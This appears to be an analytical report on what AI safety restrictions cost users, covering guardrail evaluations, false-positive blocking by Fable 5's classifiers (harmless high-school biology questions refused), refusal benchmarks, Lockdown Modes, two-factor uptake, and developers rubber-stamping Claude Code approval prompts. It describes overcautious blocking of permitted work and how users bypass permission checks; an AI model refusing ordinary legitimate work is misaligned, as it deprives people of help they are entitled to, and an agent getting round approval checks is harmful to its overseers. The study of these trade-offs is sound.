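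Drops in task success are hard to compare across studies. CaMeL, the defence that Tallam cites, lowered its agent's task success by 7 points, close to SkillGuard's 6.5, but the two studies used different tasks and models, and SkillGuard's results ranged from no loss to 19.5 points depending on the agent. More importantly, a drop in task success means little without knowing how much protection came with it. SkillGuard still let through 31 of the 150 attacks in the table. A stricter version might have stopped most of those and lowered task success by 15 points, and a buyer could not tell from the comparison with CaMeL which version was the better choice. A fair comparison would use the same agent, model and tasks, and measure how much each guardrail lowers task success at the same rate of successful attacks.

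### Block rates on real traffic

Sellers have evidence of how often their restrictions interrupt paying customers, which no benchmark can supply. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it reported that the model's safeguards activated in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. It said that in the remaining sessions, Fable 5 performed effectively as well as Mythos 5.

*Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, an unsigned report, describes a test of the product run around the same time. The test used 120 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a standard collection of academic exam questions, with 15 from each of eight subjects. Claude Code returned an error message instead of an answer for 43 of the 120 questions, or 36%. Opus 4.8 answered all of them when given the same questions in the same way.

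The blocks occurred in only four subjects, covering all 15 questions in high-school biology, 11 in virology, 9 in college chemistry and 8 in college medicine. No question in mathematics, philosophy, econometrics or computer security was blocked. One blocked biology question was about natural selection in giraffes, and one blocked medical question was about which sense detects chemicals.

The author chose virology and computer security because the filter was supposed to target them, so blocks there do not count against it in the same way. Without those 30 questions, the rate is still 36% (32 of 90). In biology, chemistry and medicine alone, it was 71% (32 of 45). The sample is small, and the author took the first 15 questions in each subject instead of drawing them at random. But 15 blocks out of 15 would be very unlikely if the true rate for such questions were below about 80%.

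The student's question about giraffes was harmless, so blocking it was a false positive, and the report calls it a misfire. But the filter was working as Anthropic intended. Anthropic had announced at launch that it would send most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8 for the time being, because it wanted to release the model quickly and could not yet separate the dangerous requests from the rest. A better classifier applying the same rule would also have blocked high-school biology, so only a narrower rule could have helped the student. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that Anthropic had cut the biology blocks by about 85%, so the test describes a filter that no longer exists.

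An average below 5% is compatible with a block rate near 100% for one group of users. Suppose that 4% of all sessions concern biology and the filter steps in during every one of them, while it steps in during 0.5% of the others. The average is then

$$0.04 \times 1 + 0.96 \times 0.005 \approx 4.5\%$$

and the seller can truthfully report a figure under 5%. The biology students in this example lose the newer model entirely.

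Figures for Fable 5 from different settings show how much the rate depends on what people ask. Most of the figures in the table come from *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, which gathered results from several independent testers.

| What the rate covers | Share in which Fable 5's safeguards stepped in |
|---|---|
| Customers' sessions at launch | Under 5% |
| Tasks in Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index | About 8% |
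| Questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard academic test | 9% |
| Attempts at Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 20.9% |
| Tasks in Agents' Last Exam | About 35% |
| The 120 academic questions | 36% |
| ProgramBench, which asks for a program to be rebuilt from its compiled form | 100% |

The rows use different units. A session can contain dozens of requests and counts as flagged if any one of them is, so a rate per request would usually be lower than a rate per session. Benchmarks also contain far more science and hard engineering than ordinary traffic does. ProgramBench probably triggered the filter every time because attackers also take apart compiled programs. But the security company Endor Labs ran Fable 5 on 200 security-related coding tasks and reported no policy blocks, so "cybersecurity" is evidently too broad a category to predict which users the filter will affect.

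Traffic figures also count correct and mistaken blocks together. To isolate the mistaken ones for Fable 5.1, Anthropic built a set of harmless traffic. It sampled cybersecurity-related requests that customers had sent to two older models, Opus 4.7 and 4.8, and had an AI model pick out the sessions that were purely defensive, such as fixing known weaknesses or responding to a break-in. It then counted how many of these each new filter would block. Fable 5.1's filter blocked significantly fewer than Fable 5's but more than the less cautious filter on Opus 5, a less powerful model.

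This design gives a false-positive rate on real work, like the 0.4% that Anthropic measured for auto mode. The traffic came from older models, whose users had not yet learned which questions Fable would block, so the sample should include requests that Fable's own users have stopped sending. The design's weakness is that an AI model decided which requests counted as defensive. If that model shares the filter's blind spots, it will leave out the same borderline requests that the filter gets wrong.

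### Test sets of harmless questions

Companies also keep sets of questions that sound alarming but are fine to answer, and count how many their models refuse. Anthropic's set covers 16 areas of its usage policy in seven languages. Fable 5.1 refused none of these questions when tested without added instructions, and Fable 5 refused 0.01%.

The second figure, 0.01%, is far below the 36% in the MMLU test because Anthropic ran its test on the model alone, without the classifiers that screen traffic in the real product. Those classifiers accounted for almost all of Fable 5's refusals. Taking 0.01% as the product's refusal rate would therefore understate refusals in biology by a factor of thousands. Readers could make the same mistake with any company that reports a model's refusals but sells a product with filters around it.

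The results are more informative about a different restriction, the written instructions that Anthropic gives its models on claude.ai, its chatbot's website. These include directions on safety. Anthropic tested each model with and without the instructions and measured both kinds of error.

| Model | Harmful requests handled safely: without instructions | With instructions | Harmless requests refused: without instructions | With instructions |
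|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 94.67% | 99.53% | 0% | 0.34% |
| Fable 5 | 96.94% | 99.54% | 0.01% | 0.59% |
| Opus 5 | 96.34% | 98.54% | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Sonnet 5 | 96.67% | 99.20% | 0.59% | 1.54% |

For Fable 5.1, the instructions prevented a harmful answer to 4.86% of the harmful requests and caused a refusal of 0.34% of the harmless ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the mix of requests. If harmless questions on sensitive subjects outnumber harmful requests by a hundred to one, the instructions cause about seven needless refusals for each harmful answer they prevent. Most people would accept that ratio for questions about weapons but might not for questions about medicines. Some of the answers that the instructions prevented were closer to the medical kind. Without the instructions, most of Fable 5.1's shortfall relative to Opus 5 came from questions about illegal drugs,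 where Fable 5.1 tended to refuse the specific request and then give practical advice on reducing the danger. Anthropic graded many of these answers as failures even though they discouraged drug use.

A score of 0% also means that the test is no longer useful for comparing the best models, since none can do better. Because the test counts only refusals, a vague or watered-down reply passes as an answer, and the test misses the partial losses that Yoon and colleagues found.

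Filters use computing power too, which raises the seller's costs and can slow the answer down. The cybersecurity filter on Fable 5.1 keeps this low by working in two stages. The first is a probe, a simple detector that reads the numbers the model computes internally while it works. It screens all traffic. A separate AI model, which costs much more to run, then examines only what the probe has flagged. Anthropic based this arrangement on its Constitutional Classifiers, an earlier family of filters that it trained from written rules about what to allow and what to block. The extra computing per request is

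$$k = p + e\,q$$

where $p$ is the cost of the probe, $e$ is the share of traffic that it passes on, and $q$ is the cost of the second check. If the second check costs a quarter as much as producing the answer, running it on everything adds 25% to the bill. Running it on 4% of the traffic adds 1%, plus the probe.

Users notice this computing mainly when they pay for it directly. SkillGuard made agents process an average of 24.7% more tokens, the chunks of text by which AI companies charge developers. Its effect on running time varied, because it shortened some runs by stopping an attack early. Users who are never attacked would not get those shorter runs.

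### What users would give to be rid of a restriction

Converting a five-point gap on a benchmark into hours or money requires knowing what the failed tasks were worth to users. Economists have several ways to estimate what a feature is worth to its users, and each could be applied to a safety restriction.

A seller could loosen a restriction for a random group of users and compare them with everyone else. Because the groups are random, any difference in what people do comes from the restriction, and the comparison would also capture tasks that users had stopped attempting because of it. AI companies can already do this with A/B tests, which give different users different versions of a product. For a study of its models' emotional tone, Anthropic sampled conversations from A/B tests of Mythos 5.1 and graded about 20,000 from its chatbot and as many from Claude Code. A similar test could compare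 two settings of a filter. But many filters protect people other than the user, and no responsible seller would switch off a bioweapons filter for a random tenth of its customers. It could only compare settings that it would be willing to give everyone, so the test would measure the cost of making the filter a little stricter, but not the cost of having it at all.

The seller could then check whether users with the looser setting were more likely to stay. This is directly relevant to the erosion argument, in which customers leave for a looser rival. But few people cancel in any month, so small effects are hard to detect. If 5% normally cancel and a restriction raises that to 5.5%, the seller needs about 31,000 users in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A large AI company has that many users, unlike a university research group. Retention also doesn't measure dissatisfaction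 among users who stay.

Surveys can cover restrictions that nobody has tried yet. In a discrete-choice survey, people pick repeatedly between two imaginary versions of a product that differ in price and features. For example, a chatbot that can read live web pages might cost $20 a month, and one limited to stored copies $12. From many such choices, a researcher estimates how much each feature and each dollar changes a version's appeal. If losing live web pages lowers the appeal by 0.6 units and each extra dollar lowers it by 0.05, the feature is worth $0.6 / 0.05 = 12$ dollars a month to the average respondent. But respondents don't have to live with their choices. People who have never been refused an answer may misjudge how much it would bother them, and few have any idea how likely prompt injection is.

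Paying people to live with a restriction avoids guesswork of this kind. The lowest payment that a person will accept for keeping a restrictive mode switched on can be written as

$$w = C - P$$

where $C$ is the usefulness she expects to lose and $P$ is the value she places on the protection. Someone who would have turned the mode on anyway has a $w$ of zero or less. The payment alone therefore reveals only the difference between the two, and a person who asks for $10 may value the lost features at $11 and the protection at $1, or at $60 and $50.

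### A trial of Lockdown Mode

ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode would suit such an experiment because the owner of a personal account can turn it on and off, and because it mainly protects the person who uses it. A trial could recruit 2,000 adults who use ChatGPT at least weekly on personal accounts. It would exclude employees' workspaces, where an administrator controls the mode. Each participant would receive one randomly chosen offer of $0, $5, $10, $20 or $40 to keep the mode on for four weeks. Those who accepted would get the money at the end if the mode was still on.

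With 400 people at each price, the share who accept would be accurate to within about 5 percentage points. Plotted against price, the five shares would show how $w$ is spread across users, including how many would accept $0 and how many would refuse even $40. This is more useful than an average because the mode might cost most users little and a minority a lot, as it would if most people accepted $5 and a tenth refused $40. That pattern could not be seen in the under-5% figure for Fable 5.

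To separate $C$ from $P$, the researchers could make the same offers to a second group of 2,000, telling them which features would stop working, such as live web pages, Deep Research and connections to email, but not mentioning security or data theft until the trial was over. The payments this group accepted would reflect almost only the value of the lost features. If half of them accepted $20 while half of the first group accepted $12, the difference of $8 would be a rough estimate of what the typical user thinks the protection is worth. It would not show what the protection is actually worth, because that depends on how often attacks happen, and 4,000 people would probably experience too few in four weeks to estimate the rate.

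The main outcome would be the accepted price. A second would be the number of tasks that people finish, which they could record in a short weekly diary. The researchers would compare people by the amount they were randomly offered, not by whether they accepted, because the people with the least to lose are the most likely to accept. Suppose that 10% of those offered nothing turn the mode on and 85% of those offered $40 do, and that the second group finishes an average of 1.5 fewer tasks over the month. The mode then reduces the number of tasks finished by the people whom the money persuaded by an average of $1.5 / 0.75 = 2$ each. Some people use ChatGPT hundreds of times a month and others five, which makes a difference of 1.5 tasks hard to detect. If the number of tasks has a standard deviation of 20, the researchers would need about 2,800 people at each of those two prices, unless they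 also recorded how much each person did in the month before.

Users can suspend Lockdown Mode for a single chat, and the trial should let them. Each suspension would mark a task that the mode interfered with, and participants could describe the task in their diaries. The researchers would also want to know how many people left the mode on after the payments ended. Someone who demanded $20 at the start and then kept it on without pay either found it less of a hindrance than she had feared or forgot it was on. Asking her whether she knows it is still on would help distinguish the two explanations.

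## How many people turn on optional safety modes

Paying volunteers to keep a safety mode on is slow and expensive, but sellers can already count the users who turn one on without being paid. The same mode can have a tiny uptake or a respectable one, depending on which users are included in the total. Low uptake therefore does not by itself show that most customers would rather have the features than the protection, which the second premise of the erosion argument requires.

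Suppose that a product has 1,000 users, of whom 40 are at high risk of the attack that an optional mode prevents. Half of the 40 know that the mode exists, half of those turn it on, and nobody else does. Ten people then use the mode, which is 1% of all users, 25% of the users at high risk and 50% of the high-risk users who have heard of it. Overall uptake can be written as

$$u = r\,k\,e + (1-r)\,o$$

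where $r$ is the share of users at high risk, $k$ is the share of those who know of the mode, $e$ is the share of those who then turn it on, and $o$ is the share of everyone else who turns it on. If 2% of the other 960 users turned it on out of general caution, overall uptake would nearly triple, to 2.9%. The mode would still protect only ten of the 40 people who needed it.

### Apple's Lockdown Mode

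Apple introduced Lockdown Mode for the iPhone, iPad and Mac in 2022 as a defence against mercenary spyware, which private companies sell to governments for hacking specific people's devices. Some of this spyware can infect a device without any mistake by the victim. For example, a phone may run an attacker's code while automatically preparing a preview of a link in a message.

Lockdown Mode removes features that attackers often exploit. According to Apple's *Lockdown Mode support*, the Messages app blocks most attachments other than certain images, videos and audio files, and FaceTime blocks calls from anyone the user has not called in the past 30 days. The phone stops joining insecure Wi-Fi networks automatically and must be unlocked to connect to a computer. Safari disables some complex web technologies, so certain sites load slowly or break. Ordinary phone calls, plain text messages and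 emergency calls still work. Schneier (2022) writes in *Apple's Lockdown Mode* that companies commonly give up security for usability and that Apple has done the reverse.

The best account of how Lockdown Mode affects daily life comes from one person. *Experiencing Apple's Lockdown Mode* (Mader, Eichenmüller and colleagues, 2026) draws on a journal that Mader, a computer scientist, kept in 2023 while using an iPhone for a month without the mode and then for three months with it. For most of that time, Mader noticed few big changes and wrote early on that the mode "could as well not be active". But it did cause some problems, and they were sometimes serious. On a hiking trip, the route map disappeared from a website, and a friend had to navigate. Messages would not open PDF or Word files. Safari lets users exempt a website they trust, but Messages has no similar option, so anyone who needs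 to open a file there has to turn off the whole mode. Mader doubted that someone who had to do this regularly would keep turning it back on.

The diary also shows that users can misjudge how much Lockdown Mode inconveniences them. When an app failed to sell Mader a transit ticket, Mader suspected the mode until other people reported the same fault. EFF, a US digital rights group, points out in a guide that users may not notice other problems. For instance, the mode stops the phone from filling in login codes that arrive by text message, which makes another security measure slightly more tiresome. A survey of users would therefore include some problems that the mode did not cause and miss some that it did.

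Mader was not at risk of a spyware attack and could switch to other messaging apps, which the mode does not restrict. A journalist who takes FaceTime calls from new sources every week would lose more. Readers commenting on MacRumors' *Apple Says No iPhone in Lockdown Mode Has Ever Been Hacked* (2026) also disagreed about how much the mode limits a phone. One wrote that it makes an expensive phone almost unusable, while another had used it for months and missed only a few websites.

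The protection appears strong. Apple said in March 2026 that it knew of no successful mercenary spyware attack on a device with the mode on, and the head of Amnesty International's security lab said his team had seen no evidence of one. Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto group that investigates spyware, has confirmed at least two cases in which the mode blocked an attack. Google's researchers found spyware that stopped its attack if it detected the mode, apparently to avoid leaving traces.

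The strength of Apple's clean record as evidence that Lockdown Mode works depends partly on how many people use it. Suppose investigators had documented 100 successful attacks on iPhones since 2022, and the mode gave no protection. If 1% of the people attacked had it on, there would still be a 37% chance that none of the 100 victims did ($0.99^{100}$). If 25% had it on, a clean record would be practically impossible. The blocked attacks and the cases where spyware aborted are better evidence, because they don't depend on how many people use the mode.

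### The figures that Apple and OpenAI leave out

Apple's support page for Lockdown Mode gives no number of users, and neither do OpenAI's announcement and help page for ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode. Mader and colleagues suspect that few people use Apple's mode, but they infer this from sparse media coverage and their own work with people at risk. They add that nobody has thoroughly assessed whether the mode reaches its intended users.

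Without usage figures, nobody outside the companies can say whether customers have rejected these modes. Even a low overall figure would not show that they had, because both companies advise most customers against the modes, and people who left them off might have been following that advice. Apple describes its mode as protection for "the very few individuals" whom sophisticated attackers might single out, and OpenAI writes that its own is "not intended for everyone".

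Apple could produce a much more useful figure by measuring how many people turn on Lockdown Mode after it warns them that spyware may have targeted them. In August 2026 it sent an unusually large batch of these warnings to customers in 110 countries, according to Citizen Lab's *‘Unprecedented’ Number of Apple Users Received Recent Spyware Alert* (2026), which repeats the advice that anyone who gets one should turn the mode on. These people know they are at high risk. If half of them had the mode on a month later, that would be good evidence that informed people in danger accept the restrictions. If only 5% did, the restrictions would probably be too burdensome, or the advice too easy to miss. Apple has not said how many people it warned.

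### Published rates for comparable choices

Companies have been more open about other optional protections, and about a few that come switched on.

| Protection | Date | Share with it on | Counted among | Starting setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-factor login, Google | January 2018 | Under 10% | Active accounts | Off |
| Two-factor login, Twitter | July to December 2021 | 2.6% | Active users | Off |
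| Two-factor login, Google | November 2024 | About 70% | Frequent users | On for some |
| Parental supervision, Instagram | End of 2022 | Under 10% | Teenagers | Off |
| Parental supervision, Snapchat | January 2024 | About 2% | US teenagers | Off |
| Windows 10 S | Early 2018 | 60% | Buyers of other makers' PCs | On |
| Teen Account limits, Instagram | April 2025 | 97% | Users aged 13 to 15 | On |

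Usage rates are low for protections that people have to turn on and high for those that are on by default. However, the rows cover different products and populations, so the table alone cannot prove that the default caused the difference. Two-factor login comes closest to a before-and-after comparison, because Google changed the setting for a large number of existing users.

### Two-factor login at Google

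Two-factor login requires proof of identity besides the password, such as a code sent to the user's phone. Google began offering it to consumers in 2011. Seven years later, Google engineer Grzegorz Milka told a security conference that fewer than a tenth of active accounts used it, according to Dark Reading's *Less than 10% of Gmail Users Employ Two-Factor Authentication* (2018). Twitter's rate was even lower and had risen by only 0.1 percentage points in six months, according to X's *Account Security*.

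Only 3.1% of users turned on two-step verification after recovering a hijacked Gmail account, according to a 2017 paper by researchers at Google and the University of California. Duo, a company that sells login security, cites the figure in its post *Two-Step Verification or Two Factor*. People whose accounts had been hijacked almost certainly knew the danger was real, though some may not have known that the option existed.

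According to CyberScoop's *Less than 10 percent of Google users turn on two-factor authentication*, Milka also said that Google had not made two-factor login the default because it feared the inconvenience would drive users away. The erosion argument describes this kind of market pressure, but here it kept a protection from becoming standard rather than removing one that users already had.

In May 2021 Google started enrolling people in two-factor login automatically, and by the end of the year it had enrolled more than 150 million. Google credits the change with a 50% decrease in compromised accounts. It also required two million YouTube creators to use two-factor login, and told Fortune (2021) that it expected all of its users to need it eventually.

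The 50% decrease is impressive, but some of it could have other causes, such as better detection of suspicious logins. Google enrolled only accounts that were already correctly configured, according to Neowin, and their owners may guard their passwords more or less carefully than other people do. Google also did not report results for a randomly chosen group of accounts that it did not enroll. However, a second proof of identity does directly stop a thief who has only the password.

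By November 2024, 70% of Google's users had two-factor login, according to *Mandatory MFA is coming to Google Cloud* (Upadhyay, 2024). The earlier figure was under 10%, but the increase doesn't show how much difference automatic enrolment made, because the two figures measure different things. The earlier one is the share of active accounts with two-factor login, while the later one is the share of frequent users of Google's services who have registered a second factor, as SC Media's *Google Cloud mandates MFA by end of 2025* explains. Someone with a protected main account and two unprotected spare ones would count as one protected account out of three by the first method, and as one protected user by the second.

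The 2021 enrolment was also too small to explain the whole increase. *Making you safer with 2SV* (Kim, 2022) says that billions of people use Google's products every day. Even if that meant only two billion, the 150 million people enrolled in 2021 would be 7.5% of them. The rest of the increase must have come from later enrolments, voluntary sign-ups, requirements for particular groups, or the change in what Google counted. Logging in also became easier over those years, as fingerprints and face scans began to replace typed codes. The default probably helped a great deal, but nobody can work out its share from these numbers.

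Google's fear that users would leave seems to have been exaggerated. After enrolling users in two-factor login in 2021, it kept extending the practice and then made it compulsory for its cloud customers, which it probably wouldn't have done if the 2021 enrolment had driven many people away. Google hasn't published how many users turned two-factor login off again or closed their accounts, so we can't check this directly. A product that is easier to leave might have lost more users, because leaving Gmail means giving up an email address that friends, banks and employers know.

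### Restrictions that come switched on

Two-factor login takes a few seconds and removes no features. Windows 10 S, the forerunner of Windows S mode, was more restrictive because it ran only apps from Microsoft's store. Some laptops came with it, and their owners could switch to ordinary Windows. In February 2018 Brad Sams reported on the technology site Thurrott that, according to Microsoft's internal data, 60% of people with laptops from manufacturers other than Microsoft had stayed with Windows 10 S. Of those who switched, 60% did so within a day of getting the laptop. Of those still using Windows 10 S after a week, 83% stayed with it.

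Of all buyers, 40% left the mode, including 24% who left on the first day. If the 60% who stayed were 83% of those remaining after a week, about 72% of buyers were still in the mode at that point. That means roughly 4% left between the first day and the end of the week, and another 12% left later. A large minority evidently wanted a program that the restriction blocked and removed the restriction almost at once. Inertia did not keep people in the mode when the inconvenience was large and obvious.

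The 60% who stayed may have liked the protection, never needed an outside program, or not known that they could switch. Many of the laptops were cheap models for schools and light use, so their buyers probably needed other software less than the average Windows user does. Most users of expensive workstations might have quickly turned off the same restriction.

The person who turns on parental controls is usually not the person they restrict. Evan Spiegel, the head of Snapchat's parent company, told a US Senate hearing in January 2024 that about 400,000 of the app's 20 million American teenage users had linked their accounts to a parent's. The Washington Post reported that month that fewer than 10% of teenagers on Instagram had parental supervision switched on at the end of 2022. Parents themselves lose almost no usefulness from these controls, so a reluctance to lose features cannot explain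 much of their inaction. But setting up supervision takes some effort and the teenager's cooperation, and many parents may not know that the tools exist.

Instagram later placed teenagers in restricted Teen Accounts automatically. Its owner, Meta, said in April 2025 that 97% of those aged 13 to 15 had kept the restrictions. But users under 16 need a parent's permission to loosen them, so the figure includes teenagers who wanted fewer limits but were refused or were afraid to ask.

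### What low uptake shows

Economists infer what people want from what they choose, an approach called revealed preference. By this reasoning, people who leave a safety mode off must value the features they would lose more than the protection, since the mode is free and takes a minute to turn on. If most people leave it off, most would welcome a product with fewer restrictions, and a seller that imposed the mode on everyone would lose customers to one that did not.

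This inference holds only if people know about the mode, understand the risk and find it easy to change the setting. The evidence on Apple's mode casts doubt on all three conditions. The mode is widely available, since 94.4% of iPhones run a version of the software that includes it. But Mader and colleagues found that a user has to open the privacy settings, scroll to the bottom, read a long explanation, confirm twice, enter a passcode and restart the phone. They also interviewed democracy activists and found that people at risk may never have heard of the mode. In a 2020 study that they cite, only 5 of 50 Black Lives Matter activists mentioned hacking or weaknesses in their devices as a concern.

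Inertia alone can produce low uptake. Let $w$ be, as before, the lowest payment a person would accept for having the mode on, and let $s$ be the lowest payment she would accept for the trouble of changing the setting. She turns on a mode that was off only if $w < -s$, and turns off a mode that was on only if $w > s$. Everyone in between keeps the setting the product came with. If 10 people in 100 want the mode enough to turn it on, 35 dislike it enough to turn it off, and 55 don't care enough to do either, uptake will be 10% when the mode starts off and 65% when it starts on. The 10% figure therefore doesn't show that the other 90% prefer the features.

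Low uptake can also mean that people have judged their own risk correctly. Suppose spyware targets one iPhone owner in 100,000 each year, and an attack would do the victim $200,000 of harm. The mode is then worth at most $2 a year to the average owner, who could lose more than that from a single missing map. For a reporter with a 1% chance of being targeted, it is worth up to $2,000 a year. If the reporter turns it on and the other owners don't, uptake is tiny even though everyone has chosen well.

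That explanation fits two-factor login much less well, because password theft threatens ordinary people. The stolen credentials that Google collected in 2016 included 67 million valid Google passwords, according to CyberScoop. The low uptake of two-factor login before 2021 therefore had more to do with ignorance, inertia or dislike of the inconvenience than with people correctly judging that they were safe.

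A seller could distinguish these explanations by treating randomly chosen groups of users differently. One group would get a clear explanation of the mode and its costs, with the setting left off. Another would get the same explanation with the mode already on and an obvious way to turn it off. Each explanation for low uptake predicts a different result:

| Why people had left the mode off | Explained, but left off | Explained and switched on |
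|---|---|---|
| They prefer the lost features | Few turn it on | Many turn it off |
| They did not know about it | Many turn it on | Most keep it |
| Changing it is too much trouble | Few turn it on | Most keep it |
| They are rightly unconcerned about the risk | Mainly people at high risk turn it on | Low-risk users turn it off if it gets in their way |

The results for people at high risk would have to be separate from everyone else's. Otherwise they wouldn't show whether most users left the mode off because they preferred the features or because they correctly judged their risk to be low. Users may also take a default as advice from the seller. Apple tells people who are about to turn on Lockdown Mode that most users are never targeted. If it turned the mode on for everyone instead, many would reasonably conclude that the danger had grown. Adding a third group that had to choose yes or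 no during setup, with neither option preselected, would reduce this problem.

Even a well-designed experiment of this kind would measure only whether people accept all the restrictions together. Someone might accept every restriction in Apple's Lockdown Mode except the block on PDF files, and would still be counted as unwilling. Apple already allows one exception, letting users turn the older, less secure 2G phone network back on without leaving the mode. It could also make the least troublesome restrictions standard for all customers. One MacRumors reader suggested starting with the block on automatically joining insecure Wi-Fi. Mader and colleagues think Apple may see making the full mode standard as a competitive disadvantage, but it would have much less reason to worry about a restriction that hardly anyone would notice.

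## How people respond to repeated approval prompts and warnings

When a product warns its users or asks for their approval, the protection depends on how they respond each time, and people get used to prompts. Such a restriction can therefore be switched on for every user and protect very few of them. The share of users who have it switched on doesn't show this, because it includes developers who approve every command without reading it.

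The share of dangerous actions that approval prompts stop is

$$p = q\,c$$

where $q$ is the share of dangerous actions for which the product still asks, once users have switched off some of its prompts, and $c$ is the share of those requests that users refuse. The designer hopes that both are close to 1. If users have switched off the prompts for half of the dangerous actions and refuse a fifth of the rest, the restriction stops only 10%, and they still spend time on the prompts that remain.

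### Browser warnings

Habituation is the weakening of a person's response to something that keeps recurring. *A Week to Remember*, by Weinberger and Felt, describes an experiment in which people in a brain scanner looked at repeated security messages. Their brains did less visual processing after a single exposure, and much less after thirteen. False alarms add a separate problem, because someone who has dismissed twenty warnings about a site that turned out to be fine has good reason to doubt the next one.

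Laboratory studies in the 2000s suggested that people ignore most security warnings. Akhawe and Felt's *Alice in Warningland* (2013) checked this against more than 25 million warnings that Chrome and Firefox showed during ordinary browsing. The table gives the share of warnings that users clicked through to reach the page.

| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Site may install malicious software | 7.2% | 23.2% |
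| Site may steal passwords (phishing) | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Browser cannot verify the secure connection (SSL) | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Most people heeded the malware and phishing warnings, which were almost always correct. SSL warnings were much less reliable, because both eavesdroppers and badly configured websites set them off. Chrome users clicked through the most common type of SSL error more often than the rarer ones (82%, against 57% for expired certificates) and decided faster. Habituation would produce this pattern, although the study could not measure how many of the ignored warnings were false alarms.

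Google then tried to get more people to heed the SSL warning. In *Improving SSL Warnings*, Felt, Ainslie and colleagues tested new versions on randomly chosen users of pre-release Chrome in 2014. Simpler wording in the old layout raised the share who heeded the warning only from 30.9% to 32.1%. A new layout with the same simple wording raised it to 58.3% by making the button back to safety bright blue and the option to proceed hard to see. After Google released this version to everyone, the share rose from 37% to 62%, and it was still 61% several months later.

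But people understood the new warning little better than the old one. When the researchers offered two answers to what might happen if someone ignored it while checking email, 49% chose the right one, no better than guessing. The layout had steered people to safety without informing them, which works in a browser because they can usually turn back without losing much. A coding assistant can't steer users towards "no" in the same way, because nearly every command it proposes is part of the job they gave it. Most Chrome users also saw at most one SSL warning a month, so the redesign's lasting success is weak evidence about prompts that appear dozens of times a day.

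Google next made Chrome repeat the warning less often. Chrome had discarded a user's decision to proceed whenever the browser restarted, so anyone who relied on a misconfigured site kept seeing the same warning. Weinberger and Felt randomly assigned users to versions that stored the decision for different lengths of time. People heeded 56% of warnings under the old policy, 70% when Chrome stored the decision for a week and 75% when it stored it for three months. However, storing the decision for longer would also prolong the exposure of anyone who had wrongly dismissed a warning about a real attack. When the warning returned, 26% of people in the three-month group reversed their earlier decision, compared with 21% in the one-week group and 16% under the old policy. Google introduced the one-week policy in September 2015.

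Some of that improvement comes from how the warnings are counted. As Akhawe and Felt explain, a person might leave one suspicious site and visit another nine times despite the warning. If the browser warns her every time, she ignores 90% of its warnings. If it remembers her choice, she ignores one of two warnings, or 50%, though she visits the same sites. People may therefore heed a larger share of warnings without paying more attention to each one.

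### How developers treat Claude Code's prompts

Before auto mode, Claude Code asked for approval before most file changes and shell commands (typed instructions that can do almost anything on a computer). Anthropic says developers had to make dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day and approved 97% of the prompts. In March 2026 it had reported 93%. If Anthropic counted the same way both times, the share of prompts that users refused fell from 7% to 3% in under five months, though Claude may also have been proposing fewer bad commands.

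Anthropic found that users reject 39% of the plans Claude submits for approval, compared with 3% of commands. They evidently do read some of what Claude shows them. But a developer may reject a plan simply because she prefers another design, and a routine command rarely gives her a reason like that. The gap between the two rates therefore overstates how much less attention users pay to commands than to plans.

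Many users had also reduced $q$ by changing their settings. In June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule letting some shell commands run without approval, and the share was growing by about a percentage point a week. Anthropic says that 5% allowed every shell command and another 43% had rules that were practically as broad. If these are shares of all active users, almost everyone who wrote a rule removed most of the protection.

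Sixty-two percent of users had at some point either bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. This figure combines two very different choices, since switching off every check is far riskier than letting a command that only runs tests run without asking, which is sensible. Most worrying, 25% of interactive sessions started with checks bypassed. Some of those sessions may have run in isolated environments where the assistant could do little damage, the only places where Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* recommends bypassing checks.

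Some experienced users of Claude Code have apparently stopped approving actions in advance and instead watch the assistant and step in. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports an Anthropic study in which new users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so more often. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in the same usage records, experienced users also interrupted the assistant more often.

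Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers. Among those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents were more likely to do this, so ignorance of the danger can't be the whole explanation. The sample came from social media, referrals and a paid survey site and does not represent developers in general, but the survey shows the same pattern without relying on Anthropic's data.

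The prompts themselves may be part of the problem. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of AI agents damaging files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had automatic approval switched on, and in 31 the prompt didn't give enough information for a sensible decision (some cases involved both). The prompts showed the command but not what it would do to the user's files. Because the study collected only reports of damage, it can't be used to estimate how often approval goes wrong.

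Reviewers of finished code seem to become less strict too. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) compared people's earlier and later reviews of code that AI agents had submitted to public software projects. The approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, while comments on specific lines fell by 22%. Approvals of code written by people fell over the same period, so the reviewers had not become more lenient in general. Yu and colleagues think habituation under a growing workload explains the evidence better than the alternative, which is that reviewers may have learned, correctly, that the agents deserved more trust. These reviewers still withheld approval most of the time, unlike the developers who approve 97% of Claude Code's prompts.

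### Showing people a dangerous command

To find out whether people would stop a dangerous command, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. Partway through each session, one approval prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on which behaviour, and the dangerous command never ran, even if they approved it.

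Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 (89.0%) of the same commands, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers refused just six that the classifier would have allowed, so requiring approval from both would have raised the catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Some of that decline may arise because testers who approve everything quickly could reach the fiftieth prompt sooner than careful ones. But testers approved about 83% of dangerous commands even at the start, so tiredness during the session explains little of the overall failure. They may have brought a habit of approving prompts from earlier work, failed to understand the commands, or seen no reason to care.

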